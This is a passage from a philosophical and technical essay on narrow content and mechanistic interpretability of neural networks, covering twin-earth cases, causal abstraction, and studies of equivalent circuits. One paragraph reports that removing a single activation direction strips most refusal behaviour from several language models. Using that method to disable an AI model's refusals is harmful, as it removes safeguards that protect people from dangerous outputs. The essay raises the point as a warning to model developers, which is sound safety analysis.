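6. So hardly any two states ever have the same content, which would leave psychology without the laws Fodor wanted.

Fodor and Lepore, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, doubt that the distinction in premise 3 exists at all. If it were merely blurred, the conclusion wouldn't follow, since the line between hills and mountains is blurred and some things are still hills. They also argued that roles don't combine as meanings do. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow", but a farmer who thinks brown cows are dangerous infers "dangerous" from "brown cow" but not from either word alone.

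Block accepts that he can't appeal to truth by definition. He suggests asking how similar two meanings are, along many dimensions, instead of whether they are the same. Decision theorists made a comparable change when they replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. Fodor and Lepore replied that we can't judge similarity unless some meanings are the same. To say that two people share nine of their ten inferences from "tiger", we must already be able to say that they mean the same by "animal". This is less of a problem for two language models with the same vocabulary of tokens, because a researcher can match their inputs and outputs by spelling and work inwards.

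The holism objection doesn't apply to exact duplicates. The models on the two planets make all the same inferences, so their "water" states have the same conceptual role however many inferences we count. Block's theory therefore gives the right result in twin cases. It also distinguishes Pierre's belief about "Londres" from his belief about "London", since he draws different conclusions from them. But it has trouble with ordinary agreement between people who aren't duplicates.

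One can still ask whether a conceptual role is a content. Fodor once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the mistake of assuming that something meaningful is left when we take away a content's relations to the world. Taking the colour away from redness doesn't leave colourless redness. Block replies that the issue is merely verbal. He thinks meaning has a second factor, which connects states with what they refer to, and he doesn't mind if people call conceptual role a determinant of meaning rather than a kind of meaning. That reply is reasonable, but it lets someone who holds the causal-role claim accept everything Block says about why his duplicate jumped into the pool and never mention content.

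### A function from surroundings to reference

Fodor wanted a narrow content in 1987 that didn't depend on roles in inference. He proposed, as Stephen White had in 1982, that narrow content is whatever turns a thinker's surroundings into a broad content. In mathematical terms it is a function from contexts to broad contents. Part of the function for "water" looks like this:

| Where the thinker learned the word | What "water" refers to | When "Lake Superior is full of water" is true |
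|---|---|---|
| Earth, where the lakes hold H₂O | H₂O | when the lake is full of H₂O |
| Twin Earth, where the lakes hold XYZ | XYZ | when the lake is full of XYZ |
| A planet where some lakes hold H₂O and others XYZ | either liquid | when the lake is full of either or both |

Oscar and his duplicate share the whole table but belong in different rows. A trip to Twin Earth wouldn't move Oscar to the second row, at least for a while, so White distinguished the context in which someone acquires a thought from the context in which the thought occurs. Let f(a, o) be the reference of a term that a system acquired in context a and uses in context o. Then for the models in the twin cases,

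f(Earth, o) = H₂O for "water", whatever o is, and

f(a, live server) = the live database for "the current database", where a is the training run that both copies share.

So the mapping view can describe both twin cases in the same terms, which is a real advantage.

Fodor expected people to object that the shared content can't be stated. Oscar and his duplicate don't both think that water is wet, or that XYZ is wet, and every other English sentence has a broad content too. Fodor thought we could only "sneak up" on the content by mentioning the sentence both men would use. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, first published in 1991, Stich (2011) solves the problem with a notation. He lets "believes that [water is wet]" apply to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their exact duplicates. Oscar's duplicate then believes that [water is wet], even though he doesn't believe that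 water is wet.

The notation works, but it gives the same narrow content to everyone who has the same broad content, even when they would reason differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a chemist who knows the molecular structure of water. He and Oscar both believe that water is wet, so their beliefs get the same narrow content, although the chemist would draw many conclusions that Oscar wouldn't. Fodor's function can give their beliefs different contents. The chemist's duplicate on Twin Earth also has beliefs about H₂O, since he knows the formula and wrongly thinks it describes what comes out of his taps. The chemist's table therefore differs from Oscar's in the second row.

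Critics also object that the function has no truth conditions. If Lake Superior is full of XYZ, then the thought "Lake Superior is full of water" is true for Oscar's duplicate and false for Oscar, so their shared content doesn't determine whether the thought is true. Fodor admitted this and said that narrow content has truth conditions only relative to a context. That doesn't seem so bad, because the sentence "I'm ill" also has no truth value until somebody says it, and we still understand it.

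A more serious problem is that the table tells us little about the thinker. To fill it in, we need a theory of how words come to refer and a description of each planet. The thinker's state contributes only by staying the same in every row, and we still have to specify what must stay the same. Block and Robert Stalnaker pointed out in 1999 that a mental symbol identified by its shape alone might mean, in some contexts, that dogs have fur. Those contexts don't belong in the table for "water". With a language model, we could exclude them by keeping all the weights fixed, but that would also fix the state's whole causal role. That role would then explain what the model does with the state, leaving the table to tell us only what the state refers to in each place.

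### Scenarios that a thought endorses

We can get truth conditions from Fodor's table by asking, for each context, whether the thought is true in that context. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks that it contains water. The thought is true if he learned the word from H₂O and the beaker holds H₂O, or if he learned it from XYZ and the beaker holds XYZ. It is false if he learned the word from H₂O and the beaker holds sulphuric acid. Oscar can work this out without knowing the chemical makeup of the lakes. But the method covers only contexts in which somebody has the thought, so it can't count the thought that someone is thinking as false in a world without thinkers, where it should be false.

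Chalmers developed a version that avoids this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a scenario is a complete hypothesis about how the world might be and where in it one is, which nobody can rule out without appealing to experience. A thought endorses a scenario if someone who accepted that things really are that way should accept the thought. Its narrow content is the set of scenarios it endorses. "The lakes contain water" endorses both the scenario with H₂O in the lakes and the one with XYZ, because a person who learned that the lakes had always held XYZ would conclude that water is XYZ. "Water is H₂O" endorses only the first.

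Scenario content works well for the two servers. Let S be the set of scenarios in which the database that the agent is connected to holds only test data. Both copies have a thought whose content is S. If s_A and s_B are the actual situations of the copy on the test server and the copy on the live server, then

s_A ∈ S and s_B ∉ S,

so the thought is true for one copy and false for the other, although its content is the same. The shared content helps explain why both copies send the command, and the difference between s_A and s_B explains why only one command succeeds. Earlier it looked as if only a content that depends on the surroundings could be right or wrong about them. Scenario content can be wrong even though the system's internal state fixes it.

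Critics doubt that anyone can describe scenarios without words like "water", which themselves need a context. With a language model, it is also hard in practice to find out which scenarios a state endorses. Chalmers notes that a model's verdict on many questions depends on the prompt, and thinks this suggests that it makes different judgements at different times. He also finds it hard to say whether a model's attitudes are mainly about words or about the world too. If they were only about words, the scenarios would differ in what texts people write and not in what fills the lakes. To settle such questions, researchers would have to look at which inferences the model makes. They would then face Block's question of which inferences reveal the content and which are mistakes.

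### Doing without content

Stich thinks psychologists should stop looking for narrow content and instead classify states by their syntax. He accepts Fodor's picture of the mind as a machine that responds only to the form of its representations, but he thinks a brain state has its syntactic form because of how it interacts with other states, not because of a visible feature like the shape of a letter. Stich calls two states the same in "fat syntax" if they have basically the same causal connections with stimuli, behaviour and other states, which makes fat syntax a kind of causal role.

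Stich argues that narrow content sorts states too coarsely, and uses Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer, as an example. If a friend had told Keller that there was a fat cat in the room, she would have believed it, as Stich would if a friend told him. Both beliefs have the same broad content, and so the same bracketed content. But the sight or sound of a cat would also give Stich this belief, and it wouldn't have given it to Keller. A theory of how beliefs come about has to distinguish the two beliefs, which a classification by narrow content can't do.

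Kenneth Taylor objected that Fodor's function might distinguish the two beliefs, since they could have different broad contents in some contexts. Stich answers that it would then distinguish almost everybody, and only exact duplicates would ever share a content. He is probably right, but this holism objection, usually raised against theories of content, applies in much the same way to fat syntax, which does without content. Any two people differ a little in what would convince them that there is a cat in the room, which is why Stich says "basically the same", and so he needs a standard of similarity as much as Block does.

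Coarse classifications are also useful. Keller and Stich would both have stepped carefully because they believed there was a cat in the room and didn't want to tread on it. A theory that explained their behavior separately would leave out this shared reason. Stich's argument shows only that some laws of psychology need finer categories than narrow content provides.

Stich's other complaint is that ascriptions of content are vague. He says competent speakers will agree in one conversation that a state clearly has a certain content, and agree in another that it clearly doesn't. Narrow content that is derived from broad content inherits this instability. The complaint therefore applies to Fodor's version, and even more to the bracket notation, but it has less force against Block, who doesn't start from broad content. Stich also says in a footnote that he was thinking of older computer models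 of the mind, and that neither his account nor Fodor's fits neural networks comfortably. Most of his case still applies to them, because a unit in a network has causal connections with inputs, outputs and other units whether or not it has anything like a syntax.

### Two matching thoughts in one thinker

In *Précis of narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) summarise their book *Narrow Content* (2018), which attacks all these theories of shared content at once. They allow that narrow contents exist in a trivial sense, since one could assign the same content to every thought and duplicates would then share it. They ask whether a narrow content can do anything useful, such as determining, together with a thought's circumstances, whether the thought is true. If two duplicates have matching thoughts and only one of the thoughts is true, their narrow contents are the same, so the circumstances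 must differ, and the question is what those circumstances have to include.

In one of their examples, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250", but only Varnsen is right. They live in the same world, so the circumstances must include who is thinking. Loop Lady's inner life repeats itself exactly, and she has matching thoughts at different times that differ in truth, so the circumstances must also include the time. Scenarios already specify both the thinker and the time. But Mirror Man has a perfectly symmetrical brain, and each half is thinking "Kit is human". The name refers to a person in the left half's thought and to a wax figure in the right half's, so the first thought is true and the second is false, even though the world, the thinker and the time are the same.

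Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne point out that if the circumstances included the particular thought, a single content would be enough for all thoughts, since any difference in truth between them would come from the circumstances. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists.

A software company could build something like Mirror Man by having one agent start two identical subprocesses at the same moment, with the same prompt, and connect one to the test server and the other to the live server. Their thoughts about "the current database" would match exactly, but one would be true and the other false. Anandi Hattiangadi has replied that Mirror Man's two hemispheres are in effect two thinkers. That reply is even more natural for the subprocesses, since each sends its own command. However, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne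 have further examples that don't allow it.

Another reply is to assign contents to a whole thinker rather than to separate thoughts. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne concede that Mirror Man would be no threat to one version of this approach. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also thinks their framework is wrong, but he believes a more traditional one strengthens the case against internalism. A content that belongs only to the whole system is of little use to a researcher who wants to know which internal state led to an output.

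Chalmers replied in a 2018 review that internalists needn't claim that exact duplicates share all their contents. A content could depend on which particular thinker or thought it belongs to, as long as it didn't depend on the surroundings. He says that this would still be "internalist enough to be interesting". That may be true for someone who wants to know whether minds depend on their environments, but it doesn't help here, because we were looking for a content that the twins share.

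The attack does less damage if narrow content only has to explain behaviour. A single content for every thought would fail that test, since it couldn't distinguish a model that is about to delete a database from one that is about to back it up. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne agree that the debate becomes interesting only when one specifies what narrow content is for, and they discuss behaviour only briefly. Mirror Man still poses some difficulty. If he thinks on the left that Kit is human and that Kit is tall, he can conclude that someone is both, but he can't properly conclude this from one thought on the left and one on the right. The contents are the same in both cases, so they don't explain the difference. Like Fred's thoughts about Clemens and Twain, Mirror Man's thoughts have to be related in the right way, and that relation is part of their causal role.

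### What an interpreter could write down

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that conceptual role can give a model's states meaning even if they don't refer to anything. They add that researchers can't determine this meaning from the model's training data or design, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. On their view, the models on the two planets mean the same thing by "water", and this shared meaning includes the connection between ditch water and boiling that leads to the advice. The shared meaning is enough to explain the tokens the models produce, but it doesn't determine which liquid would make the advice true, so it can't by itself explain why the advice works.

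Chalmers wants an interpreter to do more than this. He proposes a "thought logger", which would take the facts about a model's computation and list its goals and judgements as they occur. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. He recognises that externalism makes this harder, because the same computation could go with different attitudes in different surroundings. His two main responses are to give the interpreter facts about the surroundings as well, or to settle for narrow content. As a compromise, he suggests that the log could use broad contents where the facts are available and descriptions like "the clear liquid around here" where they aren't.

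In the first case, the interpreter of the models on the two planets also has facts about their surroundings. Chalmers counts a network's history among the facts about its computation, but the two models' training texts are identical, so the interpreter would need to know where the texts came from and what was in the lakes. The interpreter could then record in the log that one model judges H₂O from a ditch to be unsafe and that the other judges XYZ unsafe. Nobody could have written those entries in 1750. An interpreter on Earth could still have correctly written "water" about the local model without knowing any chemistry, but the same word would have been wrong about the model on Twin Earth.

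An interpreter who settled for narrow content would write the same entry for both models, but that entry would be hard to word. "The clear liquid around here" is better than "water", but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that "liquid" may have broad content too, as "water" does. Chalmers thinks such descriptions lose little explanatory power. He seems to be right in this example, since neither model's output depends on the difference between the two liquids.

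An interpreter who knew how the two servers were cabled could write that one copy takes the test database for a test database and that the other takes the live database for a test database. The second entry would alert the company to the mistake. But it would become false if a technician moved the cable, without any change in the model, so a program that read only the activations could not reliably produce it. Such a program could produce the narrow entry, that the agent takes its current database to be a test database and is about to clear it. This entry would be the same for both copies. If it appeared before the agent sent the command, somebody would have time to check the cable.

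## Different mechanisms with the same inputs and outputs

The two copies of the model on the two servers are the same internally and differ only in their surroundings. Two systems can also differ internally and still give the same output for every input. For such systems, the question is whether an explanation should distinguish between internal states when the difference never affects the outputs.

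### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block described an extreme example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A judge types remarks to a machine for an hour, and the machine types replies. Its programmers have listed every series of remarks that a judge could type in that time. For each point in each conversation, they have stored a sensible reply in a table, perhaps by imagining what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It converses as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

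Nobody could build this machine. A keyboard with 30 keys can produce 30¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸, different strings of a hundred characters, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This didn't matter to Block, because he was arguing against the view that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity to respond sensibly, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

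Now suppose that a table stored, for every prompt up to some length, the reply that the model trained on Earth would give. The model and the table would both tell people to boil ditch water. If the model's word "water" refers to H₂O because of where its training text came from, the table's word probably does too, since somebody copied the replies from the model. But the replies have different explanations. The model may have one state that represents the water as unsafe, and altering that state would change its answers to many questions. The table has a separate row for each prompt, so altering one row would change only one reply.

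### Two circuits for one function

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses two circuits that are small enough to check by hand, so they can be compared exactly. The circuits perform a task from psychology in which a child or an animal sees two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to indicate whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The answer is yes if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

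Let four bits, A₁ to A₄, stand for the pictures, and let square brackets have the value 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. One circuit, which we can call the two-step circuit, computes

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], B₂ = [A₃ = A₄], C = [B₁ = B₂],

where C is the output. The other, which we can call the direct circuit, computes

D₁ = [A₁ = A₂], D₂ = g(A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄), C = D₂.

Here g gives the right answer for the four bits. The direct circuit could look up that answer in a table with sixteen rows, like a small version of Block's machine.

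In the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not. In the two-step circuit, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the output is 0. In the direct circuit, D₁ is 1, D₂ is 0, and the output is also 0. Forcing B₁ to 0 makes it equal to B₂, so the two-step circuit's output changes to 1. Forcing D₁ to 0 does not change the direct circuit's output, because no connection leads from D₁ to the output. Doing this for all sixteen inputs gives the following counts.

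| | B₁ in the two-step circuit | D₁ in the direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which a probe correctly reads "A₁ equals A₂" | 16 | 16 |
| Inputs on which forcing the variable to 0 changes the output | 8 | 0 |
| Inputs on which reversing the variable changes the output | 16 | 0 |

The count for forcing B₁ to 0 is 8 because B₁ is already 0 on the other eight inputs.

Changing A₂ alone always reverses the answer in both circuits, so whether the first pair matches affects the output of both. However, the internal state that tracks the match affects the output only in the two-step circuit. A researcher who found D₁ with a probe could correctly label it "first pair matches", but she would be wrong to say that the circuit gets its answers by computing whether the first pair matches and using the result.

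Anyone who classifies states purely by what they track has to put B₁ and D₁ in one kind. Someone who classifies them by reference might not, depending on the theory of content. Geiger and colleagues adopt a theory on which a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. B₁ meets all three conditions. If an experimenter sets it to 0 when the first pair matches, it misrepresents the pair and makes the output wrong. The system doesn't use the information in D₁, so D₁ doesn't represent the match. This theory separates the two states correctly, but only because it makes causal role a requirement for reference. A researcher would still have to intervene to find out which state refers.

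Geiger and colleagues also show that one can translate the direct circuit into the two-step circuit by allowing interventions more complicated than setting a single variable. Setting one variable at a time clearly distinguishes the two circuits.

### Exact equivalence and agreement on tests

The circuits are input-output equivalent, meaning that the functions they compute, f and g, satisfy f(x) = g(x) for every input x. With four bits, anyone can confirm this by testing all sixteen inputs. Testing only twelve would give much weaker evidence, because the four untested inputs leave 2⁴ = 16 different functions that fit the results.

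A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could test, so researchers who say that two models behave alike usually mean that the models agreed on a sample of prompts, or only that they were about equally accurate on it. Two models that each get 99 per cent of the questions right may get different questions wrong. Whether two models behave alike also depends on what counts as the output. A model computes a score for each possible next token, and two models can give the same answer to every question while assigning that answer different scores.

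Exact equivalence is easiest to prove for networks that only multiply and add. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies these by W₂ to get the output. If Q is any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix Q⁻¹ can undo, then

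(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

So one can scramble the hidden activations with Q, unscramble them in the output weights, and get the same output for every possible input.

For example, suppose one network has hidden units h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ and outputs h₁ + h₂, while another has hidden units h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂ and outputs only h₁. Both networks add the two inputs, and in both the second hidden unit equals x₂. Setting that unit to 0 lowers the first network's output by x₂ but doesn't change the second's. The unit has the same role as B₁ in the first network and D₁ in the second.

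Braun and colleagues worked out all the weights that are optimal for a given set of training data, and found that in many of these solutions the hidden activations are almost unconstrained. In a task that linked items to places in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' activations in the shape of an elephant, and the network's outputs on the training data were still optimal.

Some neuroscientists and AI researchers compare two networks by measuring how well the activations of one predict the activations of the other. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, this score depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. The score is therefore poor evidence of whether two networks compute the same function.

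They also manipulated a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. In one test they reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, while keeping its predicted label for every training image. Its labels for other images could still have changed. But some manipulations leave the output exactly the same for every input. An experimenter can duplicate a hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit with no outgoing weights. The unit with no outgoing weights can track whatever the experimenter chooses, so it is another D₁.

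Mathematicians can construct all these networks, but training might never produce them. Braun and colleagues do not examine how a network reaches a solution, but note that common training methods seem to favour some solutions over others.

### Trained networks with equal accuracy

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry their hidden activations forward. Each network had six hidden units and learned to determine whether a string of up to six bits contained an odd number of 1s. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

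To find out which units carried the running answer, the researchers ran a network on three bits and, separately, on three other bits. They then replaced the activations of some hidden units in the first run with those from the second, and continued the first run with three more bits. If the replaced units carry the running answer, the network should continue as if it had read the other three bits. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of bits, so they could calculate the exact success rate for every set of units. They defined a network's circuit size as the smallest number of units whose replacement succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had three and one had four.

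They ran a similar test on six language models with the design of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each model has 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A second prompt repeated "Mary" instead, so the right continuation was "John". The researchers replaced the outputs of some heads with the same heads' outputs on the second prompt, and checked whether the model's preferred answer changed to match. Changing the answer took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate.

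The threshold of 90 per cent is arbitrary, and some of these counts depend on it. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the five models that differed only in their random starting point needed either two or three heads. One model's count went from two to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed above 97 per cent. The contrast with OpenAI's model is more secure, because its best pair of heads succeeded 47 per cent of the time, while the best pairs in the other five succeeded between 90 and 98 per cent of the time.

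He and colleagues found differences in larger models too. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. At the 90 per cent threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models needed exactly three.

These results show that equally accurate networks can use different numbers of components to carry an answer, but not that they use different algorithms. Two networks could update a running answer in the same way even if one spreads it over two units and the other over three. The language models' outputs also match only approximately, so their remaining mistakes might reflect the differences between their circuits.

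### The clock and the pizza

The most discussed example of a difference in algorithm is addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add this way with the 59 numbers from 0 to 58. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions, so a network can be tested on all of them.

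The networks they studied most closely place each number a at a point on a circle,

(cos wa, sin wa),

where w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. An earlier group, led by Neel Nanda, had described what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It multiplies coordinates of the two points to add their angles, using identities such as

cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = cos w(a + b).

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points. This midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of the angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, and the network then has to double the angle to get w(a + b). Pairs with different sums can have the same midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two of the 59 numbers lie exactly opposite each other, but some pairs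 come close, and their midpoints are hard to tell apart.

This weakness shows up in the scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c:

clock: cos w(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are close together on another.

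Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every token the same weight. Both answered every question correctly. When the researchers removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b. When they did the same to the ordinary network, its accuracy didn't depend on that difference. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The two networks gave the same answers, but their scores differed, so they were not exactly equivalent.

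In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues dispute that clocks and pizzas are two algorithms. They accept that the two differ at a low level but argue that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and leaves 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one.

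In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at the input to the units just after the attention layer. In both networks, these inputs arranged the pairs of numbers in the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Two coordinates captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. They then trained hundreds of networks and found that those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were very similar in this respect. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, arranged the pairs on the surface of a ring instead. But the disc is a flattened version of that ring, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat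 the two arrangements as belonging to one family.

If a disc appears inside the network that was supposed to be a clock, the original division was probably too sharp. But the networks still differ measurably. Zhong and colleagues had compared how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two numbers' points. The average similarity between the two responses was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms. The example is therefore weaker evidence for different mechanisms than it seemed in 2023.

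The dispute has lasted for years even though everyone has all 3,481 answers, which is still good evidence that perfect accuracy doesn't reveal the mechanism. The same problem can also arise for a single part of a mechanism. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing that part of the network's output for every input. This established what function the part computes, but not how.

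### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also be organised differently in ways that a count of units would miss. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that take the position of a point and return its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program produced new variations of the networks behind them. One of these networks draws a skull, and Kumar and colleagues used ordinary training to produce another that draws practically the same skull.

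Each hidden unit also has an activation at every point, so its activations can be drawn as a picture too. Many of these pictures in the Picbreeder network show recognisable regularities, such as the skull's left-right symmetry, while most of those in the trained network look like irregular patchworks. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open and close the skull's mouth. In the trained network, such changes tended to distort the output picture in ways that made little sense as changes to a skull.

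A probe on either network could probably detect whether a point lay in the mouth, but only the Picbreeder network has a part that one can adjust to change the mouth without altering the rest of the face. The study covers only a few pictures, and people selected the Picbreeder networks over many generations, so it provides little evidence about how common either kind of organisation is. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models may share the trained network's disorder.

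### Whether exact equivalents have the same behaviour to explain

One could object that if two systems give the same output for every input, there is no difference in their behaviour to explain. The two servers seem to support this. Classifying the two copies of the model separately would give two explanations of one command where one is enough. By the same reasoning, classifying the two circuits separately gives two explanations of one function.

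The cases differ because a single explanation of the delete command is true of both copies, but no single explanation that cites the circuits' internal variables is true of both circuits. We can't say that the direct circuit's output is 1 because B₁ equals B₂, since it has no such variables, and D₁ does not affect the output. An explanation that covers both circuits has to cite only the inputs and say, for example, that the output is 1 because both pairs match. This is enough for someone who only wants to know which answers the circuits give, but it leaves out which internal states produced the answer.

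Geiger and colleagues reply to a similar worry. They point out that researchers rarely want to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs, and usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs, after further learning, or on a task that nobody has defined precisely. Predicting behavior on untried inputs is a good reason to look for the mechanism when two systems have only agreed on some tests, but not when they are exactly equivalent, because they then agree on every input by definition. For exact equivalents, the reply has to rely on changes to the system itself, such as further learning.

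Exact equivalence covers only changes to the inputs, so intervening on internal states can distinguish equivalent systems. Sometimes recording those states is enough. He et al. constructed a recurrent network and a chain of units without loops whose outputs, read after two steps, have exactly the same probabilities for each input. Experiments that only set the input and read this output can never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. In a sense, using this evidence means accepting the objection's main premise, since the systems behave differently if we count their internal activity as behaviour. But by that standard very few systems are exactly equivalent, so the objection hardly ever applies.

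Internal interventions also have practical uses. He and colleagues searched the activations of five language models for a direction on which their refusals of harmful requests depended. The models refused between 65 and 91 per cent of such requests before the intervention, and at most 1.4 per cent with one direction removed. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can make the same change, so a company that releases them has good reason to worry. The company couldn't have discovered this weakness by counting refusals.

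Damage is an unplanned intervention. If B₁ gets stuck at 0, the two-step circuit gives wrong answers on the eight inputs in which the first pair matches. If D₂ gets stuck at 0, the direct circuit gives wrong answers on the eight inputs for which the right answer is yes. Only four inputs are in both groups. If the direct circuit works from a table and loses one row, it can give a wrong answer on only one input.

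Braun and colleagues found a more general version of this in their linear networks. Random errors in the inputs affect exact equivalents equally, because the consequences depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for all of them. Random errors in the weights don't affect them equally. The expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries. The networks that withstand such errors best are those with the smallest total. In all of these, the training data completely determine which inputs have similar hidden activations, so a network can't be this robust and also have its activations in the shape of an arbitrary elephant. In the digit-recognition network, adding useless units likewise made accuracy fall faster when the researchers disturbed the weights. Duplicated units did less harm, because the errors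 in the two versions partly cancelled out.

Further training can also distinguish circuits with identical inputs and outputs, because the result can depend on their internal variables. Suppose engineers freeze both circuits and attach a new output unit to each, then train it to detect whether the second pair matches. The new unit can only compare a weighted sum of the circuit's two internal variables to a threshold. On the two-step circuit, it can learn the task perfectly by copying B₂. On the direct circuit, D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, but no weighted sum with a threshold can detect whether two bits are equal, so the new unit gets at most 12 of the 16 inputs right.

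If the engineers instead want to know whether the first pair matches, both circuits do equally well, because the new unit can copy B₁ in one and D₁ in the other. A researcher who had probed the direct circuit could have predicted this, even though D₁ played no part in the circuit's earlier answers. What a state tracks can therefore be evidence of what a system could easily learn to do. After the new training, D₁ would also have a causal role in the answers, so it would be right to cite it in explaining them.

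## When two mechanisms have the same causal role

The causal-role claim is easy to apply to the copies on the two servers, which match exactly, and to B₁ and D₁, only one of which affects its circuit's output. Most comparisons are harder. For example, some of the trained parity networks carried the running answer on two units and others on three. Someone who holds the causal-role claim needs a standard for "the same causal role" that is looser than having the same numbers in the same places, because no two separately trained networks will ever meet that one. The standard must also be stricter than giving the same answers, because the circuits containing B₁ and D₁ already do that.

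### Running and translating

Many interpretability researchers use causal abstraction as the standard. It compares a detailed causal model L, such as a network, with a simpler one H, such as the two-step circuit. A map τ translates settings of L's variables into settings of H's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Let Lᵢ be the detailed model under intervention i, and let Run give the values that all of a model's variables take when it runs. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, the two maps must reach every state of H and every intervention on it, and

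τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

must hold for every intervention i that ω translates. In other words, running the network under an intervention and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for the task of comparing two pairs. Its first hidden layer computes

h₁ = max(0, A₁ − A₂), h₂ = max(0, A₂ − A₁), h₃ = max(0, A₃ − A₄), h₄ = max(0, A₄ − A₃).

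Later units add these up as s = h₁ + h₂ and t = h₃ + h₄, and produce

y = max(0, |s − t| − 0.99(s + t)).

To translate the network into the two-step circuit, let B₁ be 1 if h₁ = h₂, let B₂ be 1 if h₃ = h₄, and let C be 1 if y = 0.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the four hidden units are 0, 0, 0, 1, so y is 0.01 and C is 0. If a researcher sets h₁ to 1 and leaves h₂ at 0, as if the first pair had been 1, 0, then s and t are both 1, y is 0, and C is 1. The translated intervention, which forces B₁ to 0 in the two-step circuit, also changes C to 1.

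The match holds only for activations that the network produces in normal use. If the researcher set h₁ and h₂ both to 5, B₁ would translate as 1 and the two-step circuit would output 0. But the network's y would be 0, which translates as an output of 1. The definition avoids this conflict by letting τ leave such settings untranslated. An exact abstraction can therefore fail to cover activations that never occur in normal use.

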